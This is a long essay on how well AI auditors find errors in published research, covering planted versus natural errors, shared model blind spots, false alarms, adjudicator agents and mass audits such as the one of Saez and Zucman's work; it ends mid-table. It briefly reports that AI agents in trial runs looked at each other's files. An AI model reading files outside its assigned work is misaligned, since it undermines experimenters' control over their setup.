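Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, tested models on proofs rather than data. Every model he tried at first accepted the conclusion of a flawed proof in a famous 1985 paper by Jean Tirole, and recognized the flaw only after he steered it to the weak step. However, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the faults in two other published proofs from his first prompt, without such guidance.

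### People working with an audit agent

There is also evidence that AI can help people find more errors. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents carry out research and record every step in detail. A separate audit agent can answer a scientist's questions about this record by searching it and the code.

To test the audit agent, the research team had AI write a paper about one of the system's projects, which predicted how mutations affect proteins. The team then inserted 36 errors that made the paper misstate what the code or records showed. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to find errors. Four, chosen at random, had the paper and code and could not use AI. The other four also had the research records and the audit agent.

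| Average per person | Paper and code only | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

In the group without AI, one person found a single inserted error and the other three found none. The audit group did much better, but the sample is tiny. Random assignment would put the four people best at finding errors in the audit group once in 70 times, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. Even with the audit agent, people found only about 10% of the inserted errors on average.

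The comparison also favours the audit agent. Its users had the research records as well as AI, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The other group worked without AI, although many researchers would now use a coding agent for this task. Queen and colleagues removed the easiest errors and those almost impossible to find in an hour, so neither group's score measures recall for errors in general. Most importantly for data errors, they changed only the paper, not the data or code. Readers had to notice that the text did not match the records, which is a different task from noticing that a column is in the wrong unit.

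People may still have contributed something the agent lacked. In one session, the audit agent reported a numerical inconsistency, and the participant pointed to a figure that seemed to contradict the claim. The agent then found that the two numbers measured different things and withdrew the claim. An audit without a participant might have reported the inconsistency as an error.

In another experiment, Queen and colleagues let auditors work without people. They took 50 claims from a report on classifying stars, corrupted 25 of them, and asked an auditor to judge every claim against the research record. They scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall:

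F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect auditor scores 1, and one that calls every claim false scores 0.67, because half the claims are false. The best auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 0.965 when it had both the report and the record, but scored 0.268 when it had only the report.

GPT-5.6 Sol did far better here than the people with the audit agent, but its task was easier. It received a numbered list of claims and had to judge each one, whereas the people had an hour to search a whole paper for anything that might be wrong. The two experiments used different projects and different errors, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is what we would expect if deciding what to check is a large part of the difficulty.

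The audit agents also helped uncover a real mistake in the system's genetics research. One analysis needed groups of paralogs, which are genes that arose as copies of the same ancestral gene. The system grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so all genes starting with CD ended up in one family. CD names refer to cell-surface molecules, many of which are unrelated. The mistake, which is similar to merging data on the wrong key, compromised the conclusion of that round of research. A language model can explain what CD names mean if asked, but the research agent still used them to define families.

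## Do test scores carry over to errors nobody knows about?

AI auditors have scored much higher on CRED's planted errors than on the real discrepancies in Baumgärtner and Gurevych's test. Although the tasks differ, the gap is relevant to whether scores on planted errors predict how well an auditor will do on a new study. Supporters of AI auditing think a high score is a fair guide. Doubters expect the errors still in published studies to be harder to catch, because authors, referees and readers have already missed them.

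### Why planted errors can be easier to find

Researchers who need many planted errors often have a language model insert them. For *Tricky²* (2026), a collection of faulty programs, researchers told two models to add exactly one new bug from a predefined list of types, leave comments and formatting alone, and record where they put it. These records give the researchers a complete answer key. They acknowledge that mistakes language models make naturally would be more realistic, but consider it infeasible to collect enough of them.

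A list of error types contains only what its authors thought of. The genetics agent put every gene starting with CD into one family, a mistake few people would have thought to plant. An auditor can find everything on the list and still miss errors like this one.

Planted errors also tend to leave contradictions. Suppose a study correctly converts rainfall from inches to millimetres, and someone plants an error by deleting the line of code that does this. The paper still describes the conversion, and its table of averages still shows the correct rainfall, so an auditor can notice that the code no longer agrees with either. But if the authors never knew the column was in inches, they would have written the paper and calculated the averages with the same mistaken belief, and the code, text and table would all agree. Natural errors sometimes leave contradictions too, like the correct comment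 above the faulty line in the clock study, but an auditor can't count on it.

In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) measured the difference using code for computer chips. Each of 42 designs had a correct version, a version with a bug a language model had made while writing the design, and a version with a planted bug, usually a single changed operator. Twelve models reviewed the code without running it. They missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the planted one in 9 of 504 (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, while a natural bug is surrounded by code that a model wrote to look right. If CRED's errors were easier to catch than natural ones by the same factor, its best auditor would miss about 3% of natural errors, compared with 1% of CRED's, which would still be very good. But the factor could be quite different for data errors.

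Baumgärtner and Gurevych found a larger gap. GPT-5 detected 70% of the 543 discrepancies they had planted, but no model detected more than 46.7% of the real ones. One reason is that GPT-5 had written the planted discrepancies itself, and its score on them was disproportionately high. The planted cases were also more likely to involve code that did something other than what the paper described (78%, compared with 55% of the real cases). In a larger share of the real cases, the paper left out something important, which is the kind of discrepancy models find hardest to detect. Even so, models that did well on planted discrepancies also did well on real ones, with a correlation of 0.94 across the 22 models. Planted errors can therefore be a good way to choose between two auditors, even if they don't show how many real errors either would miss.

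Planted errors can look natural. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 programmers tried to distinguish real bugs from bugs made by a language model, and were right only 55% of the time. But they were shown each bug next to its correction and an error log, so they didn't have to find it. Planted errors could still be easier to find than natural ones.

### Errors that a model has already read about

Testing auditors on famous natural errors would avoid these problems but risk contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the material used to test it. Newspapers, blogs and a journal have described how Uzbekistan's figures distorted the climate study. If a recent model audited that study's data and flagged Uzbekistan, we couldn't tell whether it had detected the error from the numbers or reproduced it from that coverage.

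Baumgärtner and Gurevych found signs of contamination. Most of the leading models did worst on papers from 2025, which were largely or entirely too new to be in their training data. Newer papers may also be harder for other reasons, so this is only suggestive. In another test, the leading models saw only the code, without the paper, and still found about half as many real discrepancies as they had with the paper. Some of those came from the code's documentation, but the models may also have remembered the papers.

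Test errors that are both natural and unknown to the model are hard to find. Rust's group used new medical papers but planted the errors in them. The secret coding errors in the trial with 103 teams met both conditions. Errors discovered after a model's training ends could also serve. Few errors of either kind are available, and a secret error becomes much less useful as a test once someone publishes it.

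### Why scores can also be too low

A test can also make an auditor look worse than it is. Mahmud's collection originally had 120 pairs of correct and faulty designs. In six pairs, the version labeled faulty worked, and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulation software. Those six pairs accounted for half of the bugs the models had supposedly missed.

Planted errors may also be harder to catch than some natural ones. The climate study's data showed an economy losing almost 90% of its output in one year, an error that someone designing a demanding test would probably consider too obvious to plant.

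Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, tested auditors on mistakes that nobody had planted. Their system, BenchGuard, looks for faults in benchmarks for testing AI agents. One of these is BIXBench, a set of biology tasks that each have a question, a reference program that produces the official answer, and a grading method. Experts had independently reviewed 50 of the tasks and corrected 17. Tu and colleagues divided the corrections into 24 issues and counted how many each model found. A match was exact if the model identified the same cause as the experts, and partial if it only flagged the right area.

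| Auditor | Exact matches | Exact or partial |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 14 |
| All five pooled | 20 | 23 |

The best single model matched 13 of the 24 issues, or 54%, while the best models of February 2026 found about 83% of CRED's planted errors. But BenchGuard gave each model one attempt per task, capped the length of its answer, and did not let it run the code, which are tighter limits than an agent would face. Counting only exact matches is also strict, since a partial match might be enough to lead a person to the problem. On the other hand, Gemini 3.0 Flash made 114 reports on the 50 tasks, so some of its partial matches may be due more to the number of reports than to insight.

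The experts' list was also incomplete. In one task, the reference program silently dropped two samples that the question did not mention. All five models flagged this but got no credit, because the experts had not listed it. This is encouraging for data auditing, since merge errors often cause lost rows. The 24 issues provide less evidence about data errors, because 21 of them were about questions that were vague or left out necessary information.

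Completing the answer key can raise or lower recall, depending on whether the auditor found or missed the added errors. Baumgärtner and Gurevych extended their key for 20 papers by checking what three models had reported, which brought the total to 129 discrepancies. Each model had found only 41% to 56% of them. Liu and colleagues built a similar key of 55 discrepancies from the reports of the systems they were comparing. They warn that the key may lack discrepancies that every system missed, so its recall figures are useful mainly for ranking the systems.

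### Estimating what two auditors both missed

A method ecologists use to count fish in a lake can also estimate how many errors are missing from such a key. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later see how many fish in a second catch are marked. With errors, two auditors take the place of the two catches.

Suppose auditor A finds 20 real errors in a set of studies, auditor B finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. B found 12 of A's 20, so we can estimate B's recall at 60%. If B also found 60% of all the errors, its 18 must be 60% of the total, which gives

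20 × 18 / 12 = 30

The auditors found 26 different errors between them (20 + 18 − 12), so an estimated 4 remain unseen.

| | B found | B missed |
|---|---|---|
| A found | 12 | 8 |
| A missed | 6 | 4 (estimated) |

Someone has to remove false alarms first, because leaving them in would make the estimated total too high. If 3 of A's 20 reports were false and B had not made the same mistakes, the correct estimate would be 17 × 18 / 12 = 25.5, not 20 × 18 / 12 = 30.

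The auditors must also work separately. If B copies from A's report, the overlap grows and the estimate shrinks. This is a risk with AI agents. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, isolated their agents because, in trial runs, agents had looked at each other's files.

Even with separate auditors, the estimate assumes that B is as likely to find an error that A missed as one that A found. This is rarely true, because some errors are harder for everyone. Suppose there are 40 errors, 20 easy and 20 hard, and each auditor independently finds 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. On average, each finds 22 errors (18 easy and 4 hard), and they have about 17 of these in common (16 easy and 1 hard). The estimated total is then 22 × 22 / 17, or about 28.5. Together the auditors have found 27, so 13 errors remain, but the estimate implies only one or two.

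Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low, and errors that neither auditor could find don't affect it. If the 30 errors in the first example were only those visible in the code, and there were also ten wrong labels like the one in the Site 882 table, the two auditors' lists would stay the same, and so would the estimate.

BenchGuard's results allow a rough check, because we know how many of the experts' issues the models missed. If the five models' misses were unrelated, multiplying their miss rates gives the share that all five would miss:

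11/24 × 12/24 × 13/24 × 15/24 × 16/24 = 0.052

If the five models missed issues independently, we would expect all five to miss about 1.2 of the 24, but all five missed the same 4. At least that many shared misses would occur by chance about one time in thirty, so the models probably share blind spots.

With more than two auditors, we can get a better estimate from the errors that few of them found. Chao's estimator, another method from ecology, squares the number of errors found by exactly one auditor and divides by twice the number found by exactly two. Of the 24 issues, 5 were found by exactly one model and 4 by exactly two, so the estimate is 5² / (2 × 4), or about 3 issues that no model found. The models actually missed 4, so the estimate is close but still too low. This check covers only issues that the experts found, so it can't show how many both the experts and the models missed.

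### Do AI auditors share blind spots?

Two runs of the same model are not very independent. Mahmud had three models judge each piece of code five times, and they gave the same verdict all five times for 93–94% of the items. If a second audit found 19 of the first one's 20 errors and one new one, the estimate would be 20 × 20 / 19, or about 21 errors in total, even if both audits had missed many more. Longer audits probably vary more, since the agent chooses what to examine. The models Wiebe tested, for example, sometimes caught an error in one attempt and missed it in another.

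A second model from another company should be more independent, but perhaps not by much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. For auditors, this means missing the same error. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each one misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

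p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one auditor misses 10% of errors and another misses 5%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.5% of errors. That share rises to 2.2% if their misses have a correlation of 0.26, and to 2.9% if the correlation is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.26 for pairs of models from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, when they read each model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Mixing families reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%, but raised it slightly when they read the internal activity in a different way. They conclude that the second model's accuracy matters more than its family.

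Models also make the same mistakes on other tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. If this also applies to auditing, then as models get better at finding errors, a second model will catch a smaller share of the errors the first one missed.

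Results also depend on how people combine the auditors' reports. In the legal test, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. With BenchGuard, counting an issue if any model found it gave 20 exact matches, but requiring three of the five models to agree gave 11, two fewer than the best model alone. Requiring agreement removes many false alarms, but it also discards findings that few auditors make, which are the reason to add a second one.

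All of these tests asked models to judge material they were given. Two studies of agents that analyze data themselves provide more evidence about blind spots in research. At first sight, they suggest that agents think quite differently from each other. In Gao and Xiao's experiment with New York Stock Exchange data, mentioned earlier, 100 of the 150 agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents split 90 to 60 over whether to measure trading volume in dollars or in shares. Their choices also differed by model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one statistic and all the Opus agents used another.

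But the agents varied much less in other respects. All 150 estimated change by fitting a trend line over time, and none used the ratio of one period to the next, the most common method among human teams in an earlier study of the same kind. The instructions may have encouraged this by asking for an average yearly change. The agents also handled the data in similar ways. All kept only data from regular trading hours, and 85% did nothing about extreme values. Those may have been reasonable choices, but unit, timezone and merge errors arise mainly in the handling of data. Agents that disagree about whether to use dollars or shares may still all overlook a column with the wrong timestamps. A follow-up, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), concludes that agents disagree through the same kinds of choices as people, but over a narrower range.

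*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents make research more uniform. Claude Code and Codex each made 20 separate attempts to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The researchers compared these attempts with those of 20 human teams, drawn from 73 that had analyzed the same question. The agents did not settle on a single approach. Codex's methods were about as diverse as the human teams', and Claude Code ran almost three times as many analyses per attempt as Codex.

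However, the two agents' analyses resembled each other more than either agent's resembled the human teams'. The researchers scored each pair of analyses by dividing the number of choices they shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The typical score was 0.55 for Claude Code and Codex, 0.45 for Codex and humans, and 0.38 for Claude Code and humans. Both agents also chose from a narrower range of countries. Only 10% of Claude Code's attempts and 5% of Codex's included Eastern Europe, compared with 25% of the human teams. Most of the agents' attempts would therefore have missed an error in the Eastern European data.

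There is some evidence that agents can also differ in how they handle data. In another part of the study, the agents tried to reproduce an earlier paper on the same question. The income column in that paper's data used 999,996 to mean "no answer", and neither the paper nor its supplement explained how to treat that value. The agents interpreted this and other undocumented details differently across attempts, so their samples varied by up to about 1,000 people. Disagreement like this would give an auditor a reason to look at the column.

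Neither study measured whether agents miss the same data errors, but their results suggest that two AI auditors are likely to miss more of the same errors than an AI auditor and a person would. BenchGuard also supports this, since the experts found four issues that no model matched exactly and missed the dropped samples that all five models flagged. To estimate how many errors an AI auditor has missed, a journal would therefore do better to compare the auditor's list with one from a person who hasn't seen it than with one from another model. It should still treat the estimate as a minimum, because some errors, such as a believable but wrong label, are hard for both people and AI to catch.

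## How many alarms are false, and who checks them?

A second auditor catches some errors that the first one missed, but it also adds false alarms that somebody has to rule out. False alarms are a bigger problem for serious errors than for minor ones, because serious errors are rare and an auditor can mistake many other things for them.

Suppose an AI auditor reads 100 papers that each make 200 checkable claims, or 20,000 claims in all. Of these, 500 contain a minor error and 10 a serious one. The auditor finds 80% of each kind and wrongly flags 2% of the correct claims. It rates as serious all the serious errors it finds, 5% of the minor errors it finds, and 10% of its false alarms.

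| | Reported | Graded serious |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 8 | 8 |
| Minor errors | 400 | 20 |
| False alarms | 390 | 39 |
| Total | 798 | 67 |

About half of all the reports describe real errors, but only 8 of the 67 graded serious (12%) describe errors that are both real and serious. Those 67 reports are still useful for screening, since a person who checks them all will find eight serious errors. But anyone who published them unchecked would make 59 claims of serious error that are exaggerated or false.

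In some kinds of audit, it is realistic to expect about half of the alarms to be real errors. When Kohler and colleagues had AI agents redo published analyses, problems with the AI's work caused about as many of the mismatches as problems with the human work, according to The Economist, which Cowen quotes. With better models, problems with the human work caused a larger share.

### Four mass audits

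In 2025 and 2026, several groups used AI auditors to check large sets of papers. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from two AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott scanned Project APE's 1,000 AI-written papers. The Economist worked with Refine, the service that Wiebe tested, to check 100 papers randomly chosen from those accepted by the top five economics journals in the first nine months of 2026. *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* (2026), published anonymously, audits 138 papers by the two economists, who are known for their work on inequality and taxing the rich.

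| Papers | Problems per paper | Serious problems | Who checked the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 AI papers | 4.7 | in 24–36% of papers, depending on the venue | Researchers checked all 316 findings in 60 papers |
| 1,000 AI-written policy papers | at least 1 | in 842 papers | An expert judged findings in a separate precision test |
| 100 papers from top economics journals | 41.6 | in about 10 papers | A person looked over the papers for serious errors |
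| 138 papers by Saez, Zucman and coauthors | 14.7 | 147 in total | Another AI agent |

These numbers don't show which papers are worst, because the auditors counted different things. Bianchi and colleagues told their models to report only objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and references to the wrong table, and to ignore experimental design. Refine's 4,158 issues include problems of interpretation. The auditors of Saez and Zucman's work questioned every assumption that a conclusion depended on. The discrepancies that Schwartz and colleagues flagged in 3,460 economics articles show only that a rerun gave a different number.

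The number of issues is also a poor guide to the number of serious errors. Ten or so papers in The Economist's exercise had a grave error, and even if each had three, those errors would make up less than 1% of the 4,158 issues. The human check covered only serious errors, so nobody knows how many of the other issues are real. The reviewer also gave the papers only a quick look, which could easily miss serious errors that the AI had missed too. In *Can AI do replications?*, Refine scored zero on five of Wiebe's ten known problems. The one-in-ten figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 100 papers. The true rate among these journals could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%.

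In The Economist's rough comparison, 84% of AI-written papers and 10% of human papers have a severe error at face value, although it notes that the two exercises are not directly comparable. Some of the gap could come from false alarms. If an auditor makes 100 separate checks on a paper and each has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a severe error, it will raise at least one false alarm on 63% of sound papers (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But for the true rate among the AI-written papers to be as low as 10%, the alarms on 742 of the 842 flagged papers would have to be false. That seems unlikely, so the AI-written papers probably are worse. They were also unreviewed drafts, while the human papers had passed peer review at the most selective journals in economics.

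Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott caution that any assessment like the scan is only as good as the language model that produces it. As of September 2026, they were still analyzing the results.

### A checker with measured precision

Of the four audits, Bianchi and colleagues' provides the best evidence on false alarms. They randomly chose 60 papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially substantive mistake, meaning one that could change results, alter their interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. The researchers divided the papers among themselves, examined all 316 mistakes the checker had reported in them, and confirmed 263, for a precision of 83.2%. They had built the checker, so they had some interest in a good result, but most of the claims were about algebra or arithmetic, which leaves less room for lenient judgment.

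At that precision, the finding that 99.2% of papers contain a mistake is probably close to the truth. If each report has a 17% chance of being false, independently of the others, all five reports on a paper would be false about once in 7,500 papers. The real chance is higher, since one badly scanned page can cause several false alarms. Most of the mistakes were minor, though, so the finding isn't very alarming. One paper, for example, gave the number of optimization steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table.

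The checker's precision on substantive mistakes is less certain. Among the 263 confirmed mistakes, it graded 76 as substantive and the researchers graded 86, but they agreed on only 62. The checker therefore underrated 24 mistakes and overrated 14. Its precision also depends on how many of the 53 false alarms it graded as substantive, which the overall precision of 83.2% doesn't show. The precision on substantive mistakes could be anywhere from 48% (62 of 129), if it graded all the false alarms as substantive, to 82% (62 of 76), if it graded none that way. The researchers also disagreed among themselves about which mistakes were substantive, so no checker could match all of them.

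Most of the false alarms came from misreading the papers. In one, the software that converted the PDF to text lost a square root sign, so a correct rate of 1/√n became 1/n, and the checker reported it as wrong. In another, the software lost the indentation of an algorithm, and the checker attached an "else" to the wrong "if". In a third, the checker flagged the letter Z, which the paper clearly defined as a list of probabilities, perhaps because other papers use z for something else. An auditor that opens the original code and data would avoid the first two problems but not the third. For example, it could mistake a column of temporary values called `temp` for temperatures.

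One of the confirmed mistakes resembles a unit error. A paper reported training on the first 15 million pairs of a dataset of 30 million, but the dataset has only about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so it must have remembered the size from its training. This is encouraging for data auditing, but the dataset is public and other papers describe it, whereas a model could not remember the size of a survey that nobody else has used.

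Even when a mistake is real, the proposed correction may be wrong. The checker proposed corrections for 207 real mistakes, and people judged 157 of the corrections to be right and the other 50 to be wrong or inadequate. In a separate test, the checker also missed 40% of the mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues had planted.

### What an adjudicator can remove

Bianchi and colleagues' checker used a second model to check the first one's reports and remove false alarms before any person saw them. The audit of Saez and Zucman's papers included a similar step. Two agents, one using Claude Opus 5.5 and the other GPT-6 Astra, audited each paper without seeing each other's work. A third agent, the adjudicator, then rechecked each reported problem, tried to refute it, and discarded it if the refutation succeeded.

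Suppose that of 100 findings, 50 are real and 50 are false. A good adjudicator could refute 80% of the false ones, leaving 10, while wrongly rejecting 10% of the real ones, leaving 45. Precision would rise from 50% to 82% (45 of 55), and recall would fall by a tenth.

The gain is smaller if the adjudicator makes the same mistakes as the auditor. Suppose 25 of the 50 false alarms come from a misread table. If the adjudicator reads the same faulty text, it will accept all 25. It refutes 20 of the other 25, so 30 false alarms remain beside the 45 real errors, and precision is only 60%. Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-5 for both steps, and, as one might expect, many of the false alarms that survived came from misread text. An adjudicator should check the original file instead of relying on the auditor's quotation of it.

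The adjudicator in the Saez and Zucman audit also searched for problems that both auditors had missed. This can catch more errors, but the audit's description includes no other agent that tried to refute the adjudicator's own findings. Adjudication works poorly when a finding is an objection to an assumption, because both may be defensible.

### The audit of Saez and Zucman

The audit became widely known on 28 October 2026, when the economist and blogger Tyler Cowen shared it. In a post also called *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, Cowen (2026) described the audit as extensive and thorough and called for "a radical revaluation" of Saez and Zucman's work and the policy arguments based on it.

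The audit has three grades. A major problem materially changes a core number, a moderate one affects secondary results or changes a core result modestly, and a minor one is a slip in presentation or arithmetic. These grades describe how much a problem matters, not what kind of problem it is, so a reader can't tell how many of the 2,035 are data errors. The examples on the audit's website are of very different kinds:

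| Finding | How to settle it |
|---|---|
| A monthly wealth series shows the March 2020 stock-market crash in January | Compare the series with share prices |
| Headline figures for wealth growth during Covid are a few points above the authors' own data | Recalculate them from the data |
| The auditors could not rebuild a paper's numbers from the public files | Have someone else try |
| A paper counts all corporate tax as paid by shareholders | No data file can settle it |

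The crash in the wrong month looks like a data error and resembles a timezone error on a larger scale. The failed rebuild could be the auditors' own fault. The treatment of corporate tax is an assumption, not a mistake in the data or code, though it is useful to know how much the result depends on it. Government agencies assume that workers and other investors bear part of the tax. Under their rules, by the audit's calculation, the top 1%'s tax rate has fallen by about 8 to 10 percentage points since 1950 instead of 13.

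A finding about a proposed British wealth tax falls somewhere in between. Ben Tippet and Zucman estimated the revenue from a minimum tax of 2% a year on households worth more than £100 million, with credit for the income tax they already pay. A household worth £500 million would owe £10 million before the credit. If it already pays 0.2% of its wealth (£1 million) in income tax, it would owe another £9 million, but if it already pays 1.2% (£6 million), it would owe only another £4 million. According to the audit, Tippet and Zucman used 0.2% for everyone, although the study they cite assumes 1.2% for people worth between £100 million and £1 billion.

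EconoTimes' *AI Audit Project Flags 2,035 Issues in Research* (2026) reports that this correction would reduce the estimated revenue from £10.41 billion to £8.01 billion. The audit rates the problem as major. Anyone can check it by reading the two papers, and it is a good catch if the audit describes them correctly. The paper's cover describes it as a discussion document that has not been peer reviewed. EconoTimes adds that the audit found no reply from the authors to this calculation, and that the project's website cites no independent review of its findings as a whole.

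Even the audit's summary can be misread. The phrase "69% of papers have at least one" comes immediately after the number of problems serious enough to change a headline number. EconoTimes took it to mean that 69% had at least one issue of any kind. It more likely means at least one serious problem, since the papers averaged almost 15 problems each.

Among the major and moderate problems with a clear direction, 97% overstate the paper's claim. The counts on the audit's website add up to 703 that overstate and 19 that understate. This is the audit's most damaging figure because honest mistakes should fall on both sides, so the imbalance suggests bias, but the grading rule alone could also produce it. The adjudicator graded each problem by how far it undermined the paper's headline claim. An error that made inequality look too low would not undermine a claim that inequality is high, so the adjudicator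 had reason to grade it as minor, and the 97% leaves out minor problems. Running the same audit on economists who argue that inequality has risen little would help to separate the two explanations. If 97% of their errors also overstated their claims, the audit's method would be a more likely cause of the imbalance than bias by Saez and Zucman.

### The authors' reply

Zucman responded on 29 October in posts that Kelkar (2026) quotes and describes in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*. He wrote that the work "has long been thoroughly scrutinized by the global community of researchers". He pointed out that its code and data are public, and that researchers have discussed comments and refinements at conferences and in journals for many years. He also called the promotion of the audit a hit job and Cowen a "merchant of doubt", and raised Cowen's connection to the investor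 Peter Thiel.

Zucman is right that the two sides have not met the same standard. The auditors could recalculate results because Saez and Zucman had published their files. According to Kelkar, the anonymous auditor shared no data or code that would let others check the audit. Kelkar, a Berkeley colleague of Saez and Zucman, also quotes the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who is hopeful about AI replication but thinks the failure to share them is "enough to ignore the exercise".

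Pielke's rule seems too strict for findings that a reader can check without the auditor's files, such as the tax rate in the British paper. It is reasonable for the totals, which nobody can verify without knowing how the agents reached them. Zucman appeals to past scrutiny, and years of discussion do make it less likely that an obvious error has survived. But the Uzbek figures also passed peer review, and a general defence does not show whether a specific claim about a number is right. Answering all 2,035 findings, however, would take one person more than a year at one hour each.

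### When experts disagree about what is an error

People had argued over this research long before the AI audit. The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter found a much smaller rise in American inequality than Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman had. The two groups disagree partly about how to estimate who receives the income that people don't report on their tax returns. In a reply reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), Splinter agreed with Piketty, Saez and Zucman that tax audit data imply little change in the top 1%'s share, but argued that their method raises it. He wrote that he and Auten had dealt with earlier versions of the criticisms in 2019 and 2020.

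In 2024, Piketty, Saez and Zucman published a detailed critique of Auten and Splinter's code and assumptions. Zucman said in a thread, reposted on the blog himaginary (2024), that correcting the key mistakes would produce the same rise in inequality that the three had found. He sorted the problems into empirical errors, conceptual errors and questionable assumptions. The AI audit would have been more useful if it had sorted its findings this way, because readers could then have counted the empirical errors separately. Without that separation, an auditor that adopts either team's assumptions can find "major" problems in all of the other team's papers.

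A mass audit of astrophysics had the same problem. In November 2026, Casey Handmer announced on X that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published papers. For *In defense of astrophysics*, Durrett (2026) asked the computational astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few findings about papers he already knew. The first concerned a study of how the amount of heavy elements in galaxies depends on their mass. Claude had flagged the claim that simulations match observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and did not consider it an error. Claude's proposed correction relied heavily on one method of converting measurements. Astronomers generally avoid relying on a single method because individual conversions are known to be uncertain.

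Torrey is an author of one of the papers that criticize the original claim, so he had more reason than most to side with the auditor. That makes his verdict on that finding fairly convincing, but a few familiar papers are not a random sample and can't show what share of all 872 findings are correct. Durrett also found that the announcement exaggerated the scale of the audit. It mentioned 50,000 audited papers, but the auditor had screened most of them only for signs such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and found very little. The 872 findings came from a closer look at 659 papers.

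### A narrow tool with few false alarms

DORIS (Diagnosis of Reporting Errors in Scraped Tables) avoids disputes over assumptions by checking only whether the numbers it extracts from tables in economics articles agree with each other. This requires no knowledge of economics. If a table gives a coefficient of 0.30 and a standard error of 0.20, the t-statistic is 1.5, so stars marking the result as significant at the 5% level must be wrong.

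Bruns, Herwartz and colleagues applied DORIS to 578,132 statistical tests in 3,746 articles published between 1998 and 2016 (*Automated Interpretation of Statistical Tables to Assess Reporting Errors*). They estimated a false discovery rate of 1.2% from a sample of 3,068 tests. A false discovery rate is normally the share of flagged errors that are false, which would make DORIS's precision 98.8%. If the 1.2% is instead a share of all the tests DORIS reads, its precision could be much lower, because most tests contain no error.

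The DORIS study found at least one error that changed the statistical significance of a main result in 547 of 3,677 articles (14.8%). The errors mostly made results look more significant than they were. DORIS does not grade errors by whether they undermine a paper's claim, as the adjudicator in the Saez and Zucman audit did, so its results are better evidence that authors' mistakes can tend to favor their own claims.

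DORIS would miss nearly all the data errors discussed so far. The rainfall column in inches, for example, still produces a consistent table. A tool that looked for such errors would need to interpret the numbers, and would therefore raise more false alarms. A journal could reasonably send DORIS's reports straight to authors, but a person should check an AI auditor's reports before authors receive them.

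### The work of checking

Checking an AI auditor's reports still takes much less time than auditing the papers by hand. The 4,158 issues Refine reported in 100 papers would take about 87 working days to check at ten minutes each. Auditing those papers by hand would take 1,300 days at 13 days per study, the average in Brodeur and colleagues' project. But ten minutes is enough only for simple findings, such as a mismatch between two tables. Torrey could judge the galaxy finding quickly because he already knew the field.

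Checking a random sample of findings can show how far to trust a long list. If independent experts examined 50 of the 147 serious findings about Saez and Zucman's work and confirmed 40, the precision for all 147 would probably be between about 70% and 90%. The experts should sample only from the serious findings, because precision on minor slips can be much higher, and they should record errors separately from disagreements over assumptions. The authors should also have a chance to respond before anyone publishes the totals, as authors did in Brodeur and colleagues' project.

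## What a clean report does and does not show

False alarms waste time, but someone eventually checks them, whereas an error the auditor missed goes unchecked because it isn't in the report. A clean report is one that lists no errors the auditor rated as serious. Completely empty reports are rare (the scan of Project APE's 1,000 papers found an error in every one). How much more should anyone trust a study after a clean report?

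### The chance that an error remains

How much a clean report shows depends on three numbers: the share p of studies with an error, the auditor's recall r (here, the share of faulty studies it flags), and the chance s that a sound study gets a clean report.

A study can get a clean report in two ways. Either it has an error and the auditor misses it, which happens in p(1 − r) of all studies, or it is sound and the auditor raises no false alarm, which happens in (1 − p)s of them. The chance that a study with a clean report contains an error is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

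p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)s]

Suppose 250 of 1,000 studies have an error, close to the rate Brodeur and colleagues found in leading journals. Suppose also that the auditor never flags a sound study (s = 1). With 83% recall, it misses 42.5 faulty studies on average and clears all 750 sound ones, so 42.5 of the 792.5 studies with clean reports (5.4%) still have errors. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

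| Recall | 10% of studies faulty | 25% faulty | 84.2% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 10% | 25% | 84.2% |
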